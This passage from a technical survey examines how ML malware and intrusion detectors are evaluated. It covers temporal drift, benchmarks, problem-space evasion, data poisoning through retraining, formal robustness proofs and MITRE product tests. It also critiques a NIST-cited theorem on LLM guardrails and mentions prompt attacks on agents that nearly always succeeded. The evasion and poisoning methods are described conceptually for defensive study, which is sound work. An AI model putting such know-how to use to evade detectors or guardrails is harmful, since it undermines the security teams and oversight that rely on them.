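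They also set three constraints for any such test. First, every training app must be older than every test app, a rule that earlier researchers had proposed. Second, the harmless and malicious apps within each test month must come from the same period. Otherwise, a classifier can learn to tell old apps from new ones. For instance, if the malware in a dataset predates a new Android function, any app that calls the function looks harmless. Third, the share of malware in the test data must be close to the share in the real world. Estimates for Android ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and Pendlebury and colleagues settled on 10%. Designers can choose the share in the training data.

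### Area under time

A test of this kind gives one score per month. To compare classifiers, Pendlebury and colleagues summarise the scores as the area under time (AUT):

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2, summed over k from 1 to N − 1

Here f(k) is the score in month k, usually F1, and N is the number of months. The formula averages each pair of neighbouring months and then averages the results. A classifier with a perfect score every month has an AUT of 1.

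Suppose a classifier's F1 over six months is 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.40. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.875, 0.775, 0.65, 0.575 and 0.475. They add up to 3.35, and dividing by 5 gives an AUT of 0.67.

A classifier that scored 0.67 every month would have the same AUT, and so would one that climbed from 0.40 to 0.90. AUT measures the average score, though it is meant to capture decay. A company that retrains every two months would much prefer the classifier that starts at 0.90, because the company would replace the model before its score fell. Buyers therefore need the monthly scores as well as the AUT.

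### How far the scores fell

The table gives F1 scores for DREBIN and for MaMaDroid, which models the order in which an app calls system functions. The training and test sets contain the same share of malware. The scores for the time-ordered tests are AUTs or their equivalent over two years.

| Share of malware | Order in time | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Mixed (cross-validation) | 0.98 | 0.97 |
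| 10% | Mixed (cross-validation) | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 90% | Training before testing | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 10% | Training before testing | 0.58 | 0.32 |

MaMaDroid's developers reported an F1 of up to 0.99 on data that was 86% malware. The score falls to 0.83 with a realistic share of malware, and to 0.32 when the classifier is also trained on older apps and tested on newer ones. Time order may not explain all of the second drop, because the cross-validation behind the 0.83 score also trained on about twice as many apps.

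With 90% malware in the data, the scores of 0.94 and 0.96 are not evidence that either classifier withstands two years of drift, because a classifier that labeled every app malicious would score 0.95 on the same data.

The realistic test also changed the ranking of the three classifiers that Pendlebury and colleagues examined. MaMaDroid had the best published scores but came last. A neural network that uses the same features as DREBIN came first with 0.64, although DREBIN did better for the first few months. Most of DREBIN's errors were missed malware. Its precision averaged 0.75 over the two years, but it detected only 48% of malicious apps.

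An AUT based on F1 can also improve while a classifier raises more false alarms. When Pendlebury and colleagues increased the share of malware in MaMaDroid's training data from 10% to 50%, its AUT rose from 0.32 to 0.53, but its total false positives over the two years also rose, from 274 to 4,160, or roughly 6% of the harmless apps. One track of a competition described in *DeepTrust* (2025) ranks Android detectors by AUT without limiting false positives, so the winner may raise too many false alarms to be usable.

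### Longer tests and other datasets

In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. DREBIN scored 0.85 in cross-validation and had an AUT of 0.50 over four years. The neural network, now called DeepDrebin, scored 0.84 and 0.49 on the same measures. In the yearly figures, its earlier lead over DREBIN had disappeared.

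| Test year | DREBIN | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

The neural network was better only in 2016, which was half of the original study's test period. That study had cautioned against concluding that deep learning always ages better.

A more serious problem is that two datasets can obey all three constraints and still give very different scores. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, tested five classifiers on two such datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent, using the same years from each. They trained on each year and tested on the next. DREBIN's average AUT was 0.88 on APIGraph and 0.72 on Transcendent. Transcendent is probably the same collection as Kan and colleagues' dataset, since it has exactly as many apps and covers the same years.

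Chow and colleagues traced much of the difference to choices that the constraints do not cover. APIGraph counts an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus products flag it, compared with four for Transcendent. When they rebuilt APIGraph with a threshold of two, the strongest classifier's AUT over the last 18 months fell from 0.84 to 0.68. APIGraph's harmless apps also come from Google Play, while most of its malware comes from a malware archive.

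To test the effect of such a mixture, Chow and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which harmless and malicious apps came from different markets. DREBIN largely learned which market an app came from, so its F1 was 0.90 when the test data had the same arrangement and 0.08 when they swapped the markets.

Even on one dataset, the choice of year can change which classifier performs best, an effect Chow and colleagues call "temporal luck". On the Transcendent dataset, the classifier MalScan had yearly AUTs of 0.45, 0.42, 0.53 and 0.83. A researcher who tested only on 2018 would have ranked it above DREBIN, which beat it easily in the three earlier years. Chow and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over several training years, which for MalScan are 0.56 and 0.16.

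The apps' dates may also be unreliable. Transcendent uses the date stored in each app's code file, which attackers can change and which Android's development tools have removed by default since 2016. Pendlebury and colleagues compared the dates of 25,000 sampled apps with VirusTotal's records and found no mismatches, but their data ended in 2016. If the later dates are wrong, a test can break the time-order rule unnoticed. Chow and colleagues suggest using the date on which an app appeared in its market instead.

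The case against random splits still holds, because in both TESSERACT studies, scores at a realistic 10% share of malware fell sharply once all the training apps were older than the test apps. But an AUT depends heavily on the dataset, so a vendor's figure is hard to interpret without the source of the files, the labelling threshold, the kind of date used and the results for other years.

### EMBER and EMBER2024

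The best-known benchmark for Windows malware is EMBER, which the security company Endgame released in 2018. It includes a standard classifier for comparison, along with features and labels for about a million files. Endgame could not legally share the harmless programs themselves. An updated version covers files from 2018.

Kan and colleagues trained a classifier on the first three months of EMBER's 2017 data and tested it on the next 21 months. Its AUT was 0.80, so it aged much better than the Android classifiers. Its detection rate dropped at the start of 2018, when the data switch to the newer release, whose makers deliberately included harder malware. The drop may therefore reflect that selection more than any change in the malware criminals were writing. Kan and colleagues also counted a file as malware only if at least 40 antivirus products flagged it, which favours obvious cases.

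More recent data also suggest slow drift. In *AsmRAG* (2026), an EMBER classifier's F1 fell from 0.948 on files from mid-2023 to 0.905 on files from the second half of 2024.

Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) worked with some of the original makers to build a larger successor, *EMBER2024*. It covers 3.2 million files in six formats, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDF documents. They collected the same number of files in each of 64 weeks, using the first 52 weeks for training and the last 12 for testing, and removed near-duplicates within each week. They also published the code for building the dataset, so others can repeat the procedure when the files become outdated.

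Joyce and colleagues' standard classifier detected 94.48% of the malware in the test weeks at a false-positive rate of 1%. They conclude that its features resist drift over a few weeks. But the test covers only twelve weeks, compared with TESSERACT's two years, and a single figure for the whole period would hide any decline within it. Half of the files in each week are malicious, so EMBER2024 gives a poor estimate of precision unless the tester first adjusts that proportion.

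The dataset's main novelty is a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first. At least five unrelated products flagged each file in a scan a month or more later. This is direct evidence that real attackers get past commercial products, many of which use machine learning. One reason, according to earlier research cited in *Trident* (2026), is that malware developers often submit drafts to public scanning services and revise them until nothing raises an alert. The set can't be used to estimate how often the products fail, because Joyce and colleagues gathered as many such files as they could instead of drawing a representative sample.

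They scored their classifier by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every malicious file ranks above every harmless one. The same classifier's scores differ widely between groups of malware:

| Malware in the test | Share of all test files | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| All malware from the last 12 weeks | 50% | 0.997 |
| Families absent from training | 0.9% | 0.899 |
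| Challenge set | 2% | 0.572 |

Part of the drop from the ordinary test occurs because precision falls when malware is rarer. But malware from families the classifier had never seen was even rarer than the challenge files, and the classifier ranked it far better. Rarity therefore does not explain why the challenge files, which had evaded existing products, were harder to find.

The challenge set has some weaknesses. Its files come from all 64 weeks, so many are no newer than the training data. Joyce and colleagues removed near-duplicates only within the same week. They also label a file harmless if no product detects it after a month or more. The malware that best evades detection may therefore be labeled harmless, and a classifier that correctly flags it would be marked wrong for a false positive.

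### Attacks that must produce a working program

The challenge files are real programs, whereas many published attacks on classifiers only alter feature values and never produce a file. For most malware classifiers, no function turns a changed list of features back into a program. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) formally define the conditions an attack must meet to produce a real object, such as a file.

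Let z be the original object, φ the function that computes its features, and T a sequence of changes. The attacker needs a T for which the classifier labels φ(T(z)) as harmless and which meets four conditions. The table applies these conditions to the password-guessing program from the earlier examples.

| Condition | Formal requirement | For the password-guessing program |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | T uses only changes the attacker can make | It can delay or pad its own packets but cannot rewrite the server's replies |
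| Preserved function | z and T(z) give the same result in every functional test | Each guess still reaches the server and gets an answer |
| Plausibility | T(z) passes inspection by a person | An analyst sees nothing odd in the traffic |
| Resistance to preprocessing | A(T(z)) = T(z) for every cleaning step A | The padding survives any step that discards empty packets |

Even a permitted change may have side effects. If the attacker wants to add δ to the features x, the result is usually x + δ + η, where η is whatever else had to change to keep the object valid. Padding a flow to raise its byte count, for example, also changes its average packet size. The side effects can help or harm the attack, and the attacker often can't calculate them in advance.

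Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if there is a feature-space attack within limits that allow every real change. A feature-space test can therefore rule out real attacks if its search is exhaustive and its limits are wide enough. But finding a feature-space attack guarantees a real one only if the attacker can also produce every feature change that the limits allow.

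Pierazzi and colleagues then attacked DREBIN and a hardened version of it with real Android apps, assuming the attacker knew everything about the classifier. The attack evaded both classifiers with every app it successfully generated, usually within minutes per app. This 100% success rate excludes apps on which the underlying software tool crashed. They installed and started the altered apps in an emulator, but could not check every function.

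Hardening lowered DREBIN's detection rate even before any attack. Of 5,952 malicious apps in the test data, ordinary DREBIN detected 5,330 and the hardened version 4,108, a difference of about a fifth of the malware. An attacker had to alter more features to evade the hardened version but still succeeded every time, so a vendor who advertised the larger number of changes as robustness would be misleading buyers.

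This experiment used a random split, which kept the effect of the attack separate from that of drift. With newer test apps, either could have caused the classifier to fail. The result therefore does not show how the classifiers age. The experiment also assumes full access to the model, so it cannot show how often an outsider would succeed.

### Retraining and poisoned data

The usual remedy for drift is to retrain on newly labelled files. Labelling every file is seldom practical, so many systems use active learning, in which people label only the files that the classifier is least sure about. Pendlebury and colleagues measured what this buys over two years:

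| Share labelled each month | Labels over two years | AUT, DREBIN | AUT, MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

For DREBIN, labelling 1% of the apps, or 709 apps, brought more than half of the possible gain. According to an earlier estimate, an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, labelling 709 apps takes about nine days, while labelling all of them takes 900 days, which is longer than the two-year period.

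A company could further reduce the number of labels it needs by retraining only when a monitor detects drift. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares this approach with retraining on a schedule. Such monitors may be unreliable, however. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) tracked individual malware families and found that no single measure of drift reliably predicted a loss of accuracy. With retraining every two months, accuracy stayed around 98% for four families but fell to 60% mid-year for another, wacatac.

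Retraining also does little against deliberate evasion. In *REPLICANT* (2026), active learning gave the best accuracy on ordinary files over three years, but attackers with full knowledge of the classifier still succeeded about 98% of the time. Adversarial training almost stopped the attacks but hardly slowed the classifier's decline over time. Combining the two methods let about a fifth of attacks through. A high AUT is therefore not evidence of perturbation robustness, even for a classifier that is regularly retrained.

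Retraining also lets attackers influence the model, because some of the new training files come from them. If labels come from antivirus products, a malicious file that evades those products enters the training data labeled as harmless. This would have happened with the challenge files in EMBER2024 in a system that took its labels on the first day. Such mislabeling can happen without any intent to poison the data, but an attacker who understood the procedure could submit such files on purpose, and the classifier would learn to classify similar files as harmless.

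Waiting for better labels reduces this risk. Joyce and colleagues waited at least a month before accepting a file as harmless, and Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus verdicts stop changing after about a year. But if a classifier's newest training data are a year old, it has missed a year of drift. In Kan and colleagues' test, DREBIN's AUT was 0.72 in the first year after training and 0.51 in the second.

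Human labelling avoids copying the mistakes of antivirus products, but an attacker could exploit the small number of apps that analysts label. At a rate of 1% a month, DREBIN's 709 labels amount to about 30 apps each month. An attacker who submitted 30 apps that the classifier was especially uncertain about could use up the analysts' time for that month, even if they labelled every app correctly.

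A drift monitor adds another model that someone can attack. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) examined both kinds of attack on drift detectors combined with classifiers. They found that attacks designed for a classifier work differently against a drift detector because the two differ in purpose and design. Testing the classifier alone, or only once before its first update, would leave out part of the system that an attacker can reach.

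## Formal proofs about intrusion detectors

Unlike tests with altered files or flows, formal proofs can cover alterations that nobody has tried. Standards such as ISO/IEC 24029 now describe how to assess neural networks with formal methods. Researchers have produced a few proofs about intrusion detectors. A buyer who receives one needs to know which inputs it covers and what it establishes about them.

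### Bounding a small network by hand

Consider a tiny detector that reads two numbers about a flow. The first, a, is the number of connections the sender opened in the past minute, divided by 100. The second, t, is the flow's duration in seconds, divided by 6. The password guess from the earlier examples lasted 1.8 seconds, so t = 0.3. Suppose its sender opened 80 connections, so a = 0.8. The network has two hidden units:

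h₁ = max(0, 2a − t)

h₂ = max(0, a + t)

score = h₁ − h₂ + 0.2

The detector raises an alert if the score is above 0. For the password guess, h₁ is 1.3 and h₂ is 1.1, so the score is 0.4.

If the attacker can change each input by up to 0.05, a lies between 0.75 and 0.85 and t between 0.25 and 0.35. The smallest possible h₁ is 1.5 − 0.35 = 1.15, and the largest possible h₂ is 0.85 + 0.35 = 1.2. The score can't fall below 1.15 − 1.2 + 0.2 = 0.15, and this bound is a certificate that the alert stands for every flow in the range.

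If the attacker can change each input by 0.1, the same method gives a lower bound of 1.0 − 1.3 + 0.2 = −0.1, which doesn't show whether the alert can be prevented. The bound is too low because it combines the smallest h₁, which needs a = 0.7, with the largest h₂, which needs a = 0.9. Neither sum can drop below zero in this range, so the score is exactly a − 2t + 0.2. Its lowest value is 0.7 − 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.1, so the alert still stands.

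With changes of up to 0.2, the lowest score is 0.6 − 1.0 + 0.2 = −0.2, so the property is false. The calculation also gives a counter-example, in which an attacker who makes 60 guesses a minute and keeps each connection open for 3 seconds escapes detection.

An incomplete verifier computes rough bounds and returns "true" or "unknown". A complete verifier always finds a proof or a counter-example if given enough time. That time can grow very quickly, because each hidden unit whose sum might be positive or negative creates two cases to check. Twenty such units can create about a million cases.

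### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing treats the detector as a black box. The defender adds random noise to a flow's features many times, runs the detector on each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. The robustness certificate applies to this voting procedure, called the "smoothed" detector, so a company benefits only if it runs the votes on live traffic.

Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every feature, and the winning answer has a probability of at least p, which is above one half. The smoothed detector then gives the same answer for every input whose straight-line distance from the original is less than:

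R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a share p of the distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the radius R is about 0.58.

The formula works because moving the input by a distance D moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by D. In the worst case, the probability of the winning answer falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ). It is still at least 91% after a move of 0.25, but it can fall to 50% after a move of 0.58, where another answer could win.

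Testers can't compute p exactly, so they estimate a lower bound from samples and accept a small chance that the certificate is wrong. The number of samples also limits the radius. If 10,000 noisy copies all receive the same answer, a tester can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.9993. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius then can't exceed 0.80, however robust the detector is.

### BARS

A distance that treats all features alike suits traffic as badly as the ε-ball does. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BARS*, therefore give each feature i its own amount of noise, wᵢ, and obtain a separate radius for it:

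rᵢ = wᵢ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With p = 0.99, weights of 0.25 on duration and 0.05 on packet count would give radii of 0.58 and 0.12. BARS first chooses the relative weights so that the noisy copies lie close to the boundary between classes. It then scales all the weights together until the average radius stops growing. The simpler version, BARS-L, changes only the amount of noise, while BARS-G also changes the shape of the noise distribution.

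Wang and colleagues tested BARS on three systems, including Kitsune, a detector that learns only from harmless traffic. The table shows results for Kitsune on a dataset containing traffic from Mirai, a botnet of household devices.

| Method | Seconds for 1,000 samples | Average radius |
|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN, a complete verifier | 10,055 | 0.29 |
| CROWN-IBP, which computes rough bounds | 194 | 0.28 |
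| Ordinary randomised smoothing | 13 | 0.20 |
| BARS-L | 14 | 0.34 |
| BARS-G | 20 | 0.42 |

BARS is fast enough to certify traffic soon after it arrives, but the radii are harder to compare. The two CROWN methods certify the original network, whereas the others certify a smoothed one. The figure for BARS is an average over features, so a feature that the detector largely ignores can raise it. Each feature's radius applies only when the other features stay fixed. An attacker who changed 80 features, each by the same fraction of its radius, would leave the certified region once that fraction exceeded about a ninth. The average for BARS-G also rose from 0.26 with 1,000 noisy copies per sample to 0.42 with 10,000.

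The guarantee for BARS-G is weaker than it appears in the table. Its theorem compares the original flow under one noise distribution with the altered flow under a second distribution that depends on the attacker's change. A deployed detector has no access to that change and would apply the usual noise to both flows, a case the theorem does not cover. BARS-L avoids this problem because it only rescales the noise, which makes the two distributions identical.

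Wang and colleagues also used the noise to retrain ACID, a network that sorts traffic into classes. Before retraining, every FTP password-guessing flow evaded ACID when PGD could change each feature by up to 0.2. After retraining with BARS-G, 40% did. But 85% still evaded it under another attack, which uses a neural network to generate the changes. The FTP flows came from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, whose makers had run the password-guessing attack against a closed port, so the experiment is weak evidence about real password guessing. Similar retraining lowered the false-positive rate of the drift detector CADE from 3.5% to 1.9%, which is still about 1,900 times Axelsson's limit.

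Adding noise to numeric features represents only some of the changes an attacker can make. Yan, Liu and colleagues point out in *CertTA* that attackers can insert dummy packets as well as pad or delay real ones. If a detector reads packet sizes in order, one inserted packet moves every later size back one position and may change many features at once.

### Properties that hold for every input

A local certificate, such as those from BARS, concerns one flow that the tester already has. It shows that the detector classifies every flow within a certain radius the same way, but that classification may be wrong. If the detector misses an attack, a large radius means it will also miss every similar attack within that radius.

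Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, argue that local certificates are also unreliable under drift, because certificates for most of last year's inputs guarantee nothing about new ones. They instead train classifiers with global properties, which hold for all possible inputs. One such property is monotonicity. For any two inputs x and x′ that differ only in feature j:

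if xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ, then F(x) ≤ F(x′)

F is the classifier's score, and a higher score means greater suspicion. One example is a classifier that detects cryptojacking, in which a website secretly uses visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Such sites often run many background tasks at once, so adding tasks alone should never lower a site's score. The verifier found that the first version of the classifier gave a site with three tasks a lower score than an otherwise identical site with one. Training then adjusted the classifier to remove this violation, and the verifier checked it again. The two steps repeat until the verifier finds no more violations.

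Monotonicity prevents attackers from evading detection by adding things that should look suspicious, but not by removing them. In the two-input example, an attacker could still make fewer guesses per minute, although the attack would then take longer. Chen and colleagues therefore define other properties. One requires that if the classifier is at least 98% confident that an input is malicious, changing only features that an attacker can alter very easily cannot make it classify the input as harmless.

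Satisfying the properties reduced detection only modestly. A classifier for spam accounts on Twitter satisfied five of them at once, with a 5.4% lower detection rate and a 0.1% higher false-positive rate than an ordinary XGBoost model. The increase in false positives could still matter where spam is rare.

Wang and colleagues object that a global proof cannot measure how close a particular flow lies to the decision boundary, and that engineers complete it before the detector sees live traffic. Both points are correct, and a security team might use local radii to flag suspicious flows as they arrive. But a buyer who wants assurance about traffic that doesn't exist yet needs a global property.

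### Writing rules for attack traffic

In *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, Flood (2025) applies global proofs to network intrusion detection. Flood's rules describe what certain attacks and certain harmless flows look like, and the verifier checks that the detector classifies every matching input accordingly.

The detector reads the sizes, directions, flags and timing of the first packets in a flow. It also reads the protocol and the time since the last flow between the same two addresses. Flood avoided averages and standard deviations because they depend on other features and are difficult to describe in rules. For each kind of attack, he sorted the features into three groups:

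- Related features directly help to identify the attack. For denial of service against a web server, an example is the short time between requests.
- Bounded features should not affect the answer within a certain range, such as small differences in the size of a web request.
- Unknown features have no rule, so the network learns from the data how to use them.

For denial of service, Flood combined these into four main rules.

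| Flows covered | Required answer |
|---|---|
| Connections that break the expected TCP or web-request pattern | Attack |
| Valid web requests with normal timing and a long enough gap since the previous flow | Harmless |
| Valid web requests that follow one another too quickly | Attack |
| Valid connections with unusual delays between packets | Attack |

The next step is adversarial training, in which PGD searches the region a rule describes for inputs that the network misclassifies. These inputs are added to the training data with the label the rule prescribes. Flood then passes the trained network to Marabou, a complete verifier. If Marabou finds a counter-example, a person inspects it. For instance, a flow with a negative duration cannot exist, so Flood would tighten the rule to exclude it. Some rules needed more than 40 counter-examples before they could be verified.

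The proofs depended on this training. Even for simple port scans, the network satisfied none of the rules after ordinary training.

Computing time also limits the rules. If each of ten packets may travel in either direction, Marabou must check 2¹⁰ (1,024) combinations. Flood kept only the four most common patterns, which cover about 60% of the malicious training flows and need 16 checks. With these restrictions, verifying all the rules took about eight minutes for a network with 44,000 parameters. A single rule took 41 seconds on that network but about five and a half hours on one with 2.8 million parameters.

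### Results on other datasets

Flood trained the networks on denial-of-service attacks from CIC-IDS2017. He tested them on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and on attacks he generated with different page sizes and connection speeds. The table gives F1 scores. LUCID is the denial-of-service detector from the earlier re-run.

| Test attacks | Ordinary network | LUCID | Verified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
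| Denial of service, Flood's traffic | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| SSH password guessing, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.45 | not tested | 0.89 |
| FTP password guessing, Flood's traffic | 0.49 | not tested | 0.89 |

The thesis describes the improvement on denial of service as "over 35%". F1 rose by 35 and 39 percentage points, which is a larger relative gain, but from a very low starting point. Half of the test flows were attacks, so a detector that raised an alert on every flow would have an F1 of 0.67, well above the ordinary network and LUCID.

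The gain comes from the extra training flows, not from the proof. The rules provide more varied examples than CIC-IDS2017, whose attacks are nearly identical. They also train the network to treat rapid, repeated connections as suspicious. This probably explains the good results on password guessing, which was absent from the training data but also involves rapid connections. An attack without rapid connections would be a harder test of whether the network can detect unseen attacks.

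Local robustness brought almost none of this benefit. Flood trained another network to resist changes of up to 0.1 and verified that it did so around each input, but its F1 on the other dataset was only 0.58.

Flood also applied BARS to the globally verified network. BARS produced noise that mostly pushed features below zero, their lowest valid value. Once Flood clipped the values back into the valid range, the noise no longer changed the network's answers, so BARS reported radii larger than the whole range. In the thesis's abstract, Flood presents this as outperforming certification techniques. In the chapter on the experiment, Flood more cautiously writes that BARS works as intended in more general settings and that the two methods have different aims. The chapter's description fits the evidence better, because BARS failed on a network trained for a different kind of guarantee.

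These scores do not determine the false-positive rate. With equal numbers of attacks and harmless flows, an F1 of 0.91 could mean a false-positive rate anywhere from zero to about 20%. The two public datasets also come from the same institute and have similar designs. Flood acknowledges that the experiments took place in a laboratory and did not address realistic proportions of attacks.

### Turning counter-examples into packets

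A counter-example is a list of feature values, but an attacker has to send packets. Flood therefore let the verifier change only what an attacker controls, to keep counter-examples close to real traffic. In an experiment on database injection, the attacker could enlarge packets, delay them or switch on two unimportant TCP flags, but could not alter the server's replies. Delaying packets was the most effective way to evade the detector. Enlarging packets required much bigger changes, and changing flags alone never worked. The analysis took about 12 hours per flow on a laptop.

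Flood then wrote PackGen, a program that produces packet captures. It reads a recorded attack and summarises which kinds of packet follow which, with their sizes and delays. When given a counter-example, it adjusts this summary and generates new packets with the required properties.

Flood used PackGen to produce evasive denial-of-service captures against both an ordinary and an adversarially trained network. The attacker could change packet sizes by about 20%, delay packets by about a second, or do both. Against the ordinary network, PGD and the verifier both succeeded every time. Against the adversarially trained network, the verifier outperformed PGD only when the attacker was limited to delays, with a success rate of 85.5% compared with 84%. The verifier's main advantage is that its failure to find a counter-example proves that none exists, whereas PGD might have missed one.

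Testers can replay the captures through a complete detection system, which they cannot do with feature-space attacks. However, PackGen can fill packets with random content, and Flood did not test whether the altered traffic would still overload a server. The experiment therefore does not establish that the attacks keep their function, which is one of Pierazzi and colleagues' conditions for a real attack.

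### What the proofs leave open

A verifier checks the rule it is given, even if that rule is wrong. As printed in the thesis, the rule for rapid web requests requires the network to classify them as harmless. This is almost certainly a slip in the text, but Marabou could not have detected such an error in the code. The rule for malformed connections, read literally, also treats every DNS lookup over UDP as an attack, so it makes sense only for a detector that receives only web traffic.

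Even a reasonable rule can require a detector to miss some attacks. Under the second rule in the table of rules, the detector must classify valid web requests as harmless if they have normal timing and long gaps between flows. An attacker who controls thousands of computers could overwhelm a server by having each one send an ordinary request occasionally, with long gaps between the flows from any one computer. A proof that the detector follows this rule would then guarantee that it raises no alert on those requests.

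Flood found that the verified attack rules cover 83% of the denial-of-service flows in the test data and 57% of the SSH password-guessing flows. For harmless traffic, coverage is only 2.2% in the first test and 0.12% in the second. The proofs therefore place almost no limit on false positives, which matter most when attacks are rare. Flood considers it impossible to specify malicious traffic completely, so some attacks will always fall outside what the proofs cover.

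The proofs also start from numbers that software has computed from packets. If that software makes mistakes, as CICFlowMeter did, the numbers may not describe the real connection. Flood adds that a monitor on a real network would often see only part of a flow. A proof about the neural network covers neither problem.

### NIST's theorem about guardrails

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt. The underlying paper concerns a different kind of system from AI-based security systems, so the proof does not by itself rule out guarantees for them.

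Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers language models with a policy that blocks unacceptable prompts. He first assumes an ideal system with unlimited computing power and prompt length. The set of blocked prompts is then infinite, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding harmless words. He defines a checker as a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and has a proof that the program can verify. He proves that, for every checker, some true statement related to the blocked prompts has no proof that the checker can verify.

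The proof uses the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts. Suppose the checker could verify it for one of them. A program could then search through all blocked prompts and proofs and output the first prompt x for which the checker accepts the statement. This program consists of a fixed amount of code and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. For a large enough n, the program is shorter than n bits but outputs x, which contradicts the statement. The argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

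Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. This does not follow from the proof, because the unprovable statement is about the length of programs that output a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or gets past the guardrails. Consider a policy that blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb". The set of blocked prompts is infinite and the theorem applies, but a simple word filter still catches all of them. Vassilev's second theorem, for real systems with limits on prompt length, relies on the same kind of statement and has the same gap.

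His practical conclusion may still be right. The public competition he cites, in which prompt attacks on language-model agents succeeded almost every time, is better evidence for it than the theorem.

Vassilev does not discuss intrusion detectors, and he limits his security claims to systems that must keep undesirable information from being extracted through prompts. A detector like Flood's takes a fixed list of numbers as input and must satisfy a few narrow rules. Incompleteness theorems show that no single checker can prove every truth of a certain kind, but they do not prevent a verifier from proving a particular rule about a particular network. Flood's proofs are therefore compatible with Vassilev's theorem. The practical worry about prompts applies more to language models that investigate alerts.

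NIST recommends that organisations keep searching for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This advice is sensible even without the theorem. A verified detector also needs continuing work, because retraining it to cope with drift changes the network, so the old proof no longer applies.

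## Independent tests of commercial security products

A commercial security product combines a trained model with sensors, hand-written rules and a console for analysts, and the vendor keeps changing all of these. A benchmark score or a proof about the model does not cover the other parts. Several organisations therefore test finished products by attacking a network on which the vendor has installed its software. The best-known programme is ATT&CK Evaluations, which the American non-profit MITRE has run since 2018. According to IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR*, a German trade article from October 2026, MITRE runs research centres for government agencies, and its legal status bars it from selling products or competing with industry.

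ATT&CK is MITRE's public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use. Most products in the evaluations are endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools, which record what programs do on each computer, or extended (XDR) versions that also read email, login and cloud records. Vendors such as CrowdStrike and Sophos call their products "AI-native". The evaluations test each product as a whole, so the results can't show how much of a product's success came from machine learning and how much from ordinary rules.

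### The attacks of 2025

In the round it published in December 2025, MITRE (2025) imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group that tricks employees into giving up their logins, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group. Eleven vendors took part: Acronis, AhnLab, CrowdStrike, Cyberani, Cybereason, Cynet, ESET, Sophos, Trend Micro, WatchGuard and WithSecure. The round included detection tests, in which the product monitors an attack that runs to completion, and protection tests, in which the product may block the attack. MITRE's *Infrastructure for ATT&CK Evaluations* lists 14 virtual machines for the detection tests, four of them employee desktops, and a separate network of 12 for the protection tests.

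Sophos' *Game of clones* describes both attacks from a participant's perspective. In the first, an employee receives an email about an update to the login system and signs in on a fake page. The attacker captures the session, logs in as the employee, explores a remote desktop, and uses the same login to enter the company's Amazon cloud account. The attacker then creates a new administrator in that account, finds stored passwords, and copies business data to outside storage. In the second attack, an employee opens a document that leads to a download containing a legitimate program, which loads a malicious library. The attacker moves to the server that manages the network's accounts, copies its password database, and sends out compressed files. A shorter sequence with different malware follows.

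MITRE divides the first attack into 7 steps with 62 sub-steps and the second into 9 steps with 28.

Sophos judged the test highly realistic but noted some departures from real attacks. The Mustang Panda attacker, for example, went from the first computer to the account server without first stealing credentials or gaining extra privileges. The "office" machines also belonged to the same Amazon organisation as the cloud servers, which is unusual. IT-Administrator adds that the network lacked the old systems and long lists of exceptions that cause most of the trouble in real companies.

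### What counts as a detection

For each sub-step, MITRE records whether the product reported it and in how much detail. The two highest categories require an alert that identifies the attacker's goal and technique. When the attacker copies the password database, for instance, a vague alert might report only that a program behaved suspiciously, while a detailed one would identify the theft of stored credentials. Vendors who count every category above "none" get much higher detection rates. In the 2021 round, one sub-step could produce several detections, so a careless calculation could give a rate above 100%. MITRE has since changed its measures several times, and IT-Administrator warns against comparing results from different rounds.

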